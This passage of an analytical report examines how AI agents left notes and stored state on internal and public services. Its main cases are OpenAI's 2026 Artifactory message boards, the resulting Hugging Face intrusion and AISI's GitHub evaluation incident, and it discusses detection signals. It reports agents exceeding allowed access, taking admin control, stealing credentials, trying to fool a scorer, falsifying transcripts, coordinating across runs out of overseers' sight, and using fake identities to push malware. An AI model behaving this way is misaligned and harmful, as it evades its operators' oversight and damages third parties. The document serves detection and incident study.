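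If the detection rate in the illustrative calculation were 17% instead of 90%, the detector would find about two of the ten bad sessions and still raise 10,000 false alarms. The drop for agents may not be the same. They already run in a sandbox, so an operator could train a detector on records from the same kind of sandbox it will monitor, which should help. But the tasks, tools and models will keep changing, and the harmless sessions will change with them. High laboratory accuracy makes a detector worth testing on an operator's own records, but the operator can't rely on the laboratory error rate for planning.

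Many organisations have no such detector. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates a 90% chance (range 80% to 100%) that an intruder's command and control succeeds against a small or medium-sized firm. The risk modellers based this figure on judgement rather than measurement, reasoning that few such firms restrict outgoing traffic by destination and that many lack the tools to notice anything odd in it.

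### Which signals should carry over to agents

None of the malware detectors above was built to find an agent's private notes, so any transfer is a matter of argument.

Signals from the program file should transfer least well, since an agent can write new code in every run and often doesn't need to write any. For example, an agent can use Git to upload PROGRESS.md to the stray repository, and a detector that inspected Git's program file would correctly classify Git as harmless.

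A rule against uploads from a given sandbox should transfer well, because it applies whether the agent uses Git, a browser or a script it has just written. The operator must be able to distinguish uploads from downloads, though, since many coding sandboxes need to fetch software from GitHub even if they should never send anything there.

Among network patterns, regular timing is a poor signal because agents need not keep to a schedule. Upload volume might reveal an agent that copies out a large dataset, but not one that saves a few kilobytes of notes. Unusual destinations look more promising, particularly for an operator that runs similar tasks many times. If 499 runs contact the same three sites and the 500th contacts a fourth, that run is worth checking, even if the fourth site is reputable.

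Agents may also have habits that give them away. Elastic lists several that Hugging Face's responders noticed, including competent commands followed by malformed ones and repeated attempts at things that had already succeeded. It advises using these habits as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking. Repetition may be an especially unreliable sign that an agent is storing state externally. An agent can repeat work because it has lost track of what it did, which should happen less often if it keeps good notes on a public site.

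## OpenAI's 2026 incident: notes left in a shared package store

In 2026, agents at OpenAI built up an unauthorised shared memory on a server inside the company. The server ran Artifactory, JFrog's software for storing packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers can install. OpenAI hosted its own copy so that agents in sandboxes could install packages without contacting the public internet.

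Artifactory was therefore an internal store, not a public website like GitHub or Pastebin. The case still matters for detection on public sites because it shows in unusual detail how agents come to share notes and how an operator can overlook them. OpenAI owned the server and could read everything on it and wipe it, which a company searching GitHub could not do. Its staff came across the agents' message board in May and again in June, but agents were still posting to one another in mid-July.

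Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by Wijk and colleagues, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, who studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Nearly all their data date from 7 July or later, so the account of the earlier months relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

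### A stray file, then a request

The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the store was on 20 April, according to OpenAI's timeline. The timeline doesn't give the file's contents or the agent's task, so the file may not have been a note.

OpenAI's main narrative starts on 8 May, during a training run. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended to make the task impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution. During that search, it tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory and happened to leave a file in the store.

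On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file and might see a note in Artifactory, so it wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and began to add their own.

The agents didn't have to break in to leave these notes, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages that also let them write files. Leaving a note therefore produced no failed login or blocked request for a security tool to detect, and OpenAI reports no alert from these weeks. A shared login also makes it harder to tell from the store's records which agent wrote what.

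An alarm on any upload might have worked here, since an agent that only installs packages has no need to save its own files in the store. This was less obvious in early May, when the store was seen as routine infrastructure and the notes in it were a handful of small files.

### Warnings from May to July

By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information in the notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told or what it recommended. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or its significance.

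In the meantime, the practice spread, and by 17 June agents were exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full ability.

The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

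OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. My best guess is that it was because of the nature of the test, but I have no source for this. The record supports only that the responders could match the alert to an authorised experiment in which agents were supposed to attack software.

Such a match shows who caused a port sweep, but not whether the agents had permission to scan the company's own network. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or the staff. That omission matters most when deciding whether the agents had permission.

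Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found a user account and repositories that nobody had authorised, along with other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, they also removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July without the old messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

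This was a reasonable response to a break-in, but the fixes dealt with how the agents had gained control of the server, and much less with their use of it to talk to one another. OpenAI reacted similarly to the later attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company "initially understood" that incident "primarily as a security issue", and only later as a case of models resorting to improper strategies on hard tasks.

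Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the May sighting and the June alert. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### A new board within three days

Agents were posting messages on the rebuilt server by the afternoon of 8 July. They no longer had the shared login, but the permissions needed to install packages also let them create folders in the server's cache, which stores copies of packages that agents have requested. The agents wrote their messages in the folder names. An alarm on saved files would have worked for the May notes but could have missed these messages.

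Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to one agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its ExploitGym task. The agent had been testing what it could do with the cache, hoping to find information that would help it cheat. After seven hours, it concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed from the cache that other agents were installing packages in parallel, and it posted a request for ideas.

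Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent, on finding the board, reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, using a different method. Agents had come up with the idea at least twice in a day, on a server with no old notes to copy from.

The board soon served as memory between runs. About ten hours after it began, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 decided the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. No operator had arranged this handover, which served the purpose intended for PROGRESS.md. The successor went on to organise hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board,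 and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

Messages that an agent had posted to the board also survived sandbox resets, which could return the agent to an earlier state and erase its recent memory.

Conventions spread in much the same way. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. A few hours later, another agent apparently came up with mailboxes independently, because the main list had become too long to read comfortably. The second mailbox received messages, and other agents copied the idea.

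Much of this effort stemmed from the agents' mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers that ExploitGym asked for, but they still searched for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

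OpenAI's timeline shows no internal alert between the rebuild and 19 July, although agents sent tens of thousands of messages in that period. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. The 19 July alert came from a security tool that had detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI recognised the link to Hugging Face only when it contacted the company about exposed credentials.

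The automatic alerts concerned scanning, an outage and unusual permission requests. None concerned the messages, although they were easy to find by looking in the right place. By 20 July, the part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders, including about 1.2 million messages or pieces of shared files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a sample that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary package use. A routine check of the store's contents would probably have raised questions well before then.

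### How METR and Redwood counted the agents

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents took part on the main board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than half of the messages shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% soon joined it, some perhaps only briefly.

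The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method probably over-represented the attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the main board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

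The figures for agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable. The figure for attackers probably depends more on judgement about what counts as taking part, and AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the judging. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, ran the rest. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule that out.

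OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild, from the agent thought to have first gained administrator access on 26 June. It shows that agent finding a message board, which supports OpenAI's account on that point.

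### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

The agents that wrote the May notes were stuck, and so were many of the agents on the July board. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198.

If OpenAI counted each task once, these numbers imply that the board covered at most about 213 tasks, including no more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks. A task that no model had solved was roughly 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

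ExploitGym's creators estimate that a larger share of the tasks, 30% to 40%, can't be solved with the flaw that the agent is supposed to use. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used, so an agent could have solved some of these tasks with a different one.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had a higher reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model can generate while working on a problem. Some agents ran at a much higher reasoning effort than OpenAI's public products allow. The effects of task difficulty and reasoning effort are hard to separate, because an agent may finish a solvable task before it has much reason to explore, but can keep working on an impossible one until it reaches its text limit.

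OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that can report a broken task and stop, without penalty, has less reason to search the network for help. Operators could use a task's history to decide which runs to watch. If each task had the same number of runs, watching only the tasks that have never been solved would cut the number of runs to review by more than three quarters and should still include most of the agents with a motive to ask for help. It would miss agents that leave notes out of habit.

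### What later agents inherited

The rebuild of 6 July erased the messages but not what the research model had already learned. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available. In some training tasks, a model also received a reward after using parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch, which made such behaviour more likely. Agents can therefore still know to look for a place to leave notes after an operator has deleted all the existing ones.

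Agents can also use notes and files left by agents running a different model. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the system could read, and used them to regain administrator access. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

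These agents could create new administrator credentials from the leftover material at any time, without a hidden program running on the server, so a search for suspicious programs would not have solved the problem. Responders had to find and remove the stored files and replace the keys. Agents had also put files in public Hugging Face datasets and in an account at another company, which OpenAI could not wipe by itself.

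Wijk and colleagues mention another case that they did not investigate because it fell outside the period they studied. After 13 July, a new group of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method the earlier agents had developed for proving who wrote a message.

### The search of training records

After the incident, OpenAI used AI-assisted methods to review the reasoning recorded in millions of past runs.

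During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate at which agents communicated without authorisation stayed roughly level, but the more serious cases, such as agents passing one another data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

A monitor that only counted incidents would have shown nothing unusual in that training run. It would have needed to read the messages, or the reasoning behind them, to distinguish a stray message such as "is anyone there?" from an agent sharing answers or credentials. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs and tightened its network rules.

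OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped the search. Reviewers knew from the incident what kind of behaviour to look for, so their success doesn't show that they would have spotted it in May.

OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training with its official collaboration tool, which taught models that working with other agents is useful. This is plausible, but OpenAI describes no experiment comparing models trained with and without the tool. The behaviour also occurred outside Artifactory. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise various kinds of message boards since at least May, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months.

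### The notes for "future versions"

Before OpenAI publicly described the message board, Reuters reported on notes that sounded similar. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by Calcalist, that an agent had left notes in part of OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself. The notes explained how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. One of the people also said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was connected to the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were.

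The agent may have been writing for itself, which would be innocent, or it may have meant to help agents on unrelated tasks, which would be worrying. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* listed facts that would help decide between these readings, including whether the notes were inside or outside the sandbox, whether they reached any reader, and whether the agents involved shared a score. If training had rewarded agents for one another's results, they might have learned to care about the scores of agents in general, and developers would have little control over which agents that concern extended to.

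According to OpenAI's later accounts, the Artifactory notes were outside the sandboxes, and other agents read them. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from a talk by OpenAI researchers that agents in separate experiments found one another and built on each other's work over roughly two months. By late June, agents were explicitly sharing methods for getting around network restrictions.

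The innocent explanation fits the events of May quite well, but not what agents were doing by July. The file of 8 May was an accident, and the agent that wrote the note of 12 May wanted something for its own task. By July, some agents were setting up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after their own runs had ended, when they could gain nothing from it. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent described this in its reasoning as altruistic. Other agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

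OpenAI doesn't say in its technical report whether the notes that Reuters' sources described were part of the Artifactory message board. They probably were, because the content is similar, but an agent could also have left separate notes elsewhere. The report also doesn't describe any agents disconnecting a monitoring system, so that part of the Reuters story remains neither confirmed nor specifically denied.

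## The same incident seen from the public services

In 2026, OpenAI's agents also put files on external services, including Hugging Face, public paste sites and a storage account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Anyone on the internet could read some of this material, and a few outsiders did.

### The first writes, in May

Some of OpenAI's research runs had limited web access through a service called WebCache, which fetched pages for agents under central rules. On 26 May, agents using WebCache found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. Access tokens work like passwords for programs. At 20:04 UTC, an agent used one user's token to save a file in a Hugging Face repository. OpenAI lists this as the earliest confirmed file that its agents wrote to an outside platform.

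Eleven minutes later, an agent asked Hugging Face to create a private dataset under the same token. By 20:49, 45 minutes after first storing a file on a public service, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face, in a small published application that could relay their web requests. They soon used it to search Google for a file they had failed to download.

WebCache logged the write, but OpenAI reports no alert from it. Hugging Face saw an upload from one of its users with a valid token. OpenAI says that the activity was part of an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July break-in.

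Outsiders have since found signs of earlier writes. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that agents had hijacked user accounts and tested the site for flaws as early as May. *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, gives the date as 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had taken over two accounts that day and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. There is no evidence that this gave the agents access, and neither the researchers nor OpenAI considers it part of the July attack.

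OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May. The report does describe an agent using an exposed token that day to look for a file, but the researchers complain that the activity went further.

Agents also used a German wiki as a message board. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) dates the first successful write there to 24 May, two days before the write to Hugging Face. The study attributes the posts to OpenAI's agents mainly because of the agents' names and network addresses. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and called their analysis preliminary.

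26 May is therefore probably the date of the earliest write that OpenAI had confirmed in its own records by late August. Files sent to a server on 13 May may not count as stored files, but the wiki posts clearly would if the attribution is right.

### What agents stored in July

On the evening of 9 July, agents found login details for an Organization 1 account in an archive of public pastes. They uploaded their first material 45 minutes later. Until 13 July, they used the account to store attack code, more credentials and replies from other services.

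The account belonged to a real customer whose login had leaked. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected Organization 1's own systems beyond this one account. This means that its security staff had little to notice beyond somebody with the right credentials saving files in a storage account.

Agents also sent results back through public paste services. OpenAI mentions this only briefly and doesn't name the services or say how many pastes there were, so there is much less public information about this than about what happened at Hugging Face.

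The most serious use involved public Hugging Face datasets. By the evening of 11 July, agents controlled some of the machines that process datasets for the site. They sent these machines commands through a dataset that anyone could open at the time, and the machines uploaded their results to the same dataset, making it a two-way channel in MITRE's terms.

The agents had left a fixed program on each machine that checked for new commands every five seconds. It behaved much more like ordinary malware than an agent does, so a detector that looks for regular timing might have caught it. Connections to Hugging Face would have raised less suspicion, because these machines read datasets there all day as part of their normal work, though they presumably had much less reason to upload files to one.

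The dataset also carried information between runs. That same evening, an agent in a separate evaluation listed the files and read four of the results, although it had never had access to the machines that produced them. On 12 July, some agents publicly posted encrypted secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and agents in other runs downloaded and decrypted them. These are unusually clear examples of external state on a public website because OpenAI could identify both the writing and the reading.

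Other uploads consisted of stolen data. One agent placed an encrypted copy of a private 16 MB benchmark archive in a public dataset. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system first picks out unusual events in machine and service logs. A language model then separates likely problems from the daily noise. Hugging Face detected the intrusion when several signals fitted together.

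The disclosure doesn't identify those signals. It also gives no false-positive rate, which makes it impossible to compare the system with the laboratory detectors or estimate how many false alarms its staff deal with in a normal week. The disclosure reports one success, on an attack that involved thousands of actions inside the company's own network. An agent that quietly saved a progress file in a public repository would give such a system much less activity to detect.

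Hugging Face was both the victim of the attack and the host of some of the agents' files. As far as the public record shows, it discovered the incident through the attack. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the public datasets led to the discovery.

The first confirmed command ran on one of Hugging Face's machines on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. In its announcement the following Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday or later, the agents went undetected for more than 30 hours. Hugging Face also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

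Hugging Face's fullest account is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a technical timeline published on 27 July 2026. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's animated replay of the same data, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

The investigators had Hugging Face's own logs and logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox used as a base for the attack. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got any data out of Hugging Face's production machines. Hugging Face's own logs probably contained little of this activity, so without the agents' logs the company might have lost more than a quarter of the record.

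Hugging Face used its own AI agents to go through the material, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

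Hugging Face learned a lot from all this work about what had happened, but very little about who was responsible. On 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the attack, or whether that model came from a hosted service.

### What HiddenLayer could collect

HiddenLayer found two of the agents' repositories through its routine threat monitoring while the attack was still under way. Both were open to anonymous visitors, so HiddenLayer's software listed the files and the history of changes without logging in, and downloaded what it could. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI gave the company any data. Its analysts read the files without running them.

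Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal for virus scanning, and VirusTotal kept copies that subscribers can still download. Deleting the repositories would therefore not have destroyed the evidence. HiddenLayer doesn't say whether any of the scans gave a warning.

The longer paper, HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, reports 547 objects, while the company's blog post reports 544. Both give 510 as the number retrieved. The upload times run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, or 8 hours and 36 minutes.

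That is about 8% of the campaign's 108 hours, but HiddenLayer happened to capture part of the busiest day, 11 July, when Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions and the agents were extending their access from single machines to whole clusters. However, only part of the activity in those hours passed through the two repositories.

The files included the source code of dozens of tools, the output of commands, and documents copied from Hugging Face. One file held 55 configuration records from the company's internal systems. Five others came from an AI agent's earlier security test and included the agent's private strategy notes and session transcript. The attackers had been looking for clues about their own test, and these notes were now also in a public repository.

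The agents had encrypted most of the stolen secrets and the results of their searches, so HiddenLayer couldn't read them. They had only compressed their status messages, which anyone can decompress. These messages had plain English labels, and most of the internal system names in HiddenLayer's report come from them. Somebody monitoring a public repository can therefore learn quite a lot even when an agent encrypts the valuable files.

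Some working credentials were also readable. One temporary key to a cloud account appeared two to three hours after it was issued and remained valid until 00:13, so a stranger had at least three hours to find and use it. A database password had no expiry date. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them. External storage can let strangers misuse data even if the agent never does, because the agent can't control who else visits the page.

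HiddenLayer says the files contain no trace of how the agents first got into Hugging Face, although other records show that they did. The company is confident about where the files came from because it collected them itself, but concedes that their contents alone can't establish who made them. It relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published for the link to OpenAI.

### How the two investigations met

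OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. Its internal alert of 19 July appeared unrelated to Hugging Face.

While following up that alert, OpenAI's security team examined a file that agents had stored with Organization 1. The file led them to the account, which they recognised as a place where agents had been collecting material for attacks. OpenAI arranged to preserve the contents before removing them from public view. On 20 July, responders searched the preserved files, found credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

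Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigators had found that an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison, a programmer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk about the incident, picked this exchange as the best detail in the story.

A matching credential is strong evidence of the same actor because the string is practically unique. Here it might have been misleading, because the agents had found many of their tokens in public, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The shared storage account and the server name made coincidence much less likely.

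Hugging Face's evidence contained OpenAI's server name, which is surprising because Hugging Face had said on 16 July that it couldn't identify the model. Its investigators may have found the name only later, or they may have seen it and drawn no conclusion, since attackers often route their traffic through other people's servers.

The two companies made the connection 55 days after the first write to Hugging Face on OpenAI's timeline, or 68 days after Wiedermann-Moeller's earlier date. These figures measure how long agents had been putting files on outside services before OpenAI and one of those services compared their evidence. If the May activity was unrelated to the July attack, the delay in detecting that attack is better measured from the first upload to Organization 1 on 9 July, which gives 11 days.

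When OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, it had not yet found the storage account or the credentials. It therefore had little to compare, though comparing findings then might have helped it learn more.

### Evidence that stayed online until September

The companies' investigations did not find everything. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, is by outside researchers, three of whom work at Parse, a small software company. The researchers had learned that OpenAI's agents tried to use Parse's product in June. While looking for traces of this on public sites that scan web links, they found code fragments that referred to Hugging Face's internal network.

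The agents had stored the fragments in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service. The researchers collected links from the period of the attack and put together more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. Some of these contained Hugging Face credentials. The links had been open to anyone for over two months.

Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had cancelled the credentials in July. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links, whose contents it said duplicated material it already had. The public probably learned much more about the attack from the discovery than Hugging Face did.

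The incident also shows the weakness of cleaning up one service at a time. A link shortener has no obvious reason to treat any single link as stolen data, and Hugging Face had no list of links to send to the shortener. The researchers found the trail by accident, then took about two weeks to decode what they had collected.

In another case, outsiders also seem to have been the first to notice agents' activity, this time on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. 财联社 reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff realised the harmful activity came from their own AI only after Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it.

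### One forgetful agent or many

The files suggested to HiddenLayer that the attacker had great technical ability but a poor memory. It wrote that each step seemed to come with "no durable memory of the ones before it". The agent had written the same procedure for obtaining cluster credentials at least three times, and it guessed file names when it could have listed the directory. Within six minutes, it ran one attack against six copies of the same service and got identical output. Four of its programs, each linked to a different repository, were running at once on one machine.

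From inside OpenAI, the attack looked very different. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, found about 700 agents taking part and sharing their work on an internal message board. If a single agent writes the same tool three times, it has probably forgotten the earlier versions, but with 700 agents it is more likely that three of them wrote it separately, or that one didn't like another's version. OpenAI's report supports this reading, since it describes agents in separate runs reproducing the same attack on Hugging Face.

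HiddenLayer's analysts were nearly right, since they had listed several copies running in parallel as one possible explanation. They couldn't see the message board, which was on OpenAI's server. They concluded that the agent lacked memory, although they were looking at one of the places where the agents stored it. A repository's history shows who wrote a file and when, but not whether an anonymous visitor has read it. OpenAI's records show agents in other runs picking up results from a public dataset, and HiddenLayer would not be able to see that kind of sharing.

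The inside evidence doesn't explain every repetition. Some agents did lose recent memory when their sandboxes reset, and a single agent may well have run the same attack six times in six minutes. Checking this would require matching HiddenLayer's files to individual transcripts, and nobody has published such a match.

More data from outside might not have corrected the mistake. Hugging Face had about 17,600 actions to study, and its technical timeline still describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Agents that share tools and stolen credentials, and attack from the same outside machine, can leave nearly identical entries in a victim's logs, so it may be impossible to count the attackers from the logs. An operator could therefore stop one run and believe the problem is over while hundreds of others continue.

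The toolkit's purpose was also hard to judge from the files. HiddenLayer noted that it went far beyond what anyone would need to find the answers to a test, and that nothing in it ruled out an attacker with broader aims. HiddenLayer also found a tool that searched for the benchmark's name, which correctly suggested a link to the test. The transcripts, in which agents discussed how to satisfy an imagined scorer, were much better evidence of motive.

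OpenAI already had those transcripts and the record of the first write to Hugging Face, in May. But no one looked at the right records in time, so OpenAI learned about the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement. The outside investigators who later read the transcripts concentrated on July, so they would not have come across the May write either.

The outside files can also be used to check the inside ones. Agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts and, according to Swarm traces, tried to remove evidence of their work elsewhere. They could not alter the copies HiddenLayer had already downloaded or the upload times its systems had recorded.

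To find out whether a stranger copied the cloud key during the hours it worked, an investigator would need Hugging Face's download logs and the cloud provider's record of who used the key. The transcripts and the downloaded files can't show this.

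## Agents with open internet access: what evaluators found on GitHub and other sites

AISI's evaluators deliberately gave internet access to the agents they tested between 25 and 28 July 2026, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way onto the internet before they could put files on Hugging Face. The AISI agents could reach GitHub from the start, so merely connecting to it did not break any rule that a security tool could enforce.

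### The test and the 19 actions

AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can attack computer systems. In 122 runs across seven models, it asked an agent to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. A virtual machine separated each agent from AISI's other systems but let it download tools from the internet, as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Willison (2026) was much more surprised by the complete lack of network sandboxing than by what happened next.

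In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI counted none by the remaining five models, but those models had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of taking none in nine runs.

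A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. It searched GitHub for words related to its challenge, found a project it wrongly connected with the task, and tried to add malicious code to it. The agent invented identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. After somebody publicly identified the code as malware, the agent edited its earlier posts and used a second fake account to vouch for the change. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

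### What one agent left for others

An agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. This part of the incident got less attention, but it is the most important part for detecting stored state.

AISI describes this as collaboration between agents it was testing simultaneously, so the messages may have reached agents that were already running as well as agents that started later. AISI's virtual machines kept the runs separate on its own computers, but the agents could still pass messages between runs through GitHub.

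The GPT-5.6 Sol run is the best-documented example of reuse. According to Noqta's news article *UK AI Security Institute* (2026), the agent used a GitHub access token that another agent had left exposed. It then registered accounts with six outside services to try to make a server on its own machine reachable from the internet. The server never worked as intended, and AISI found no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

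The token almost certainly came from a Mythos 5 run, since Mythos 5 took all the other unsanctioned actions. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, from the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, also calls it likely that Sol found what Mythos 5 left behind. If so, external state passed from one company's model to another's. OpenAI suspected that its own agents cooperated because they had trained with the same collaboration tool. That can't be the whole explanation here, because any agent that knows what a token is can use a working one.

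It is less clear that Sol accepted an invitation. It might have read the messages and decided to cooperate, or it might have found a token and used it without caring who left it there. The second explanation doesn't require any special interest in other agents. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI models looking for other people's exposed credentials on the same site. Sol's reasoning during its run would be the best evidence of which explanation is right.

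The later agents probably found the material by searching, since they had the same challenge and would have looked for many of the same names and phrases. An operator's staff could also search GitHub for distinctive words from the task before and after a batch of tests. This would take a few minutes and might turn up messages like these, but it would miss anything in a private repository or encrypted by an agent.

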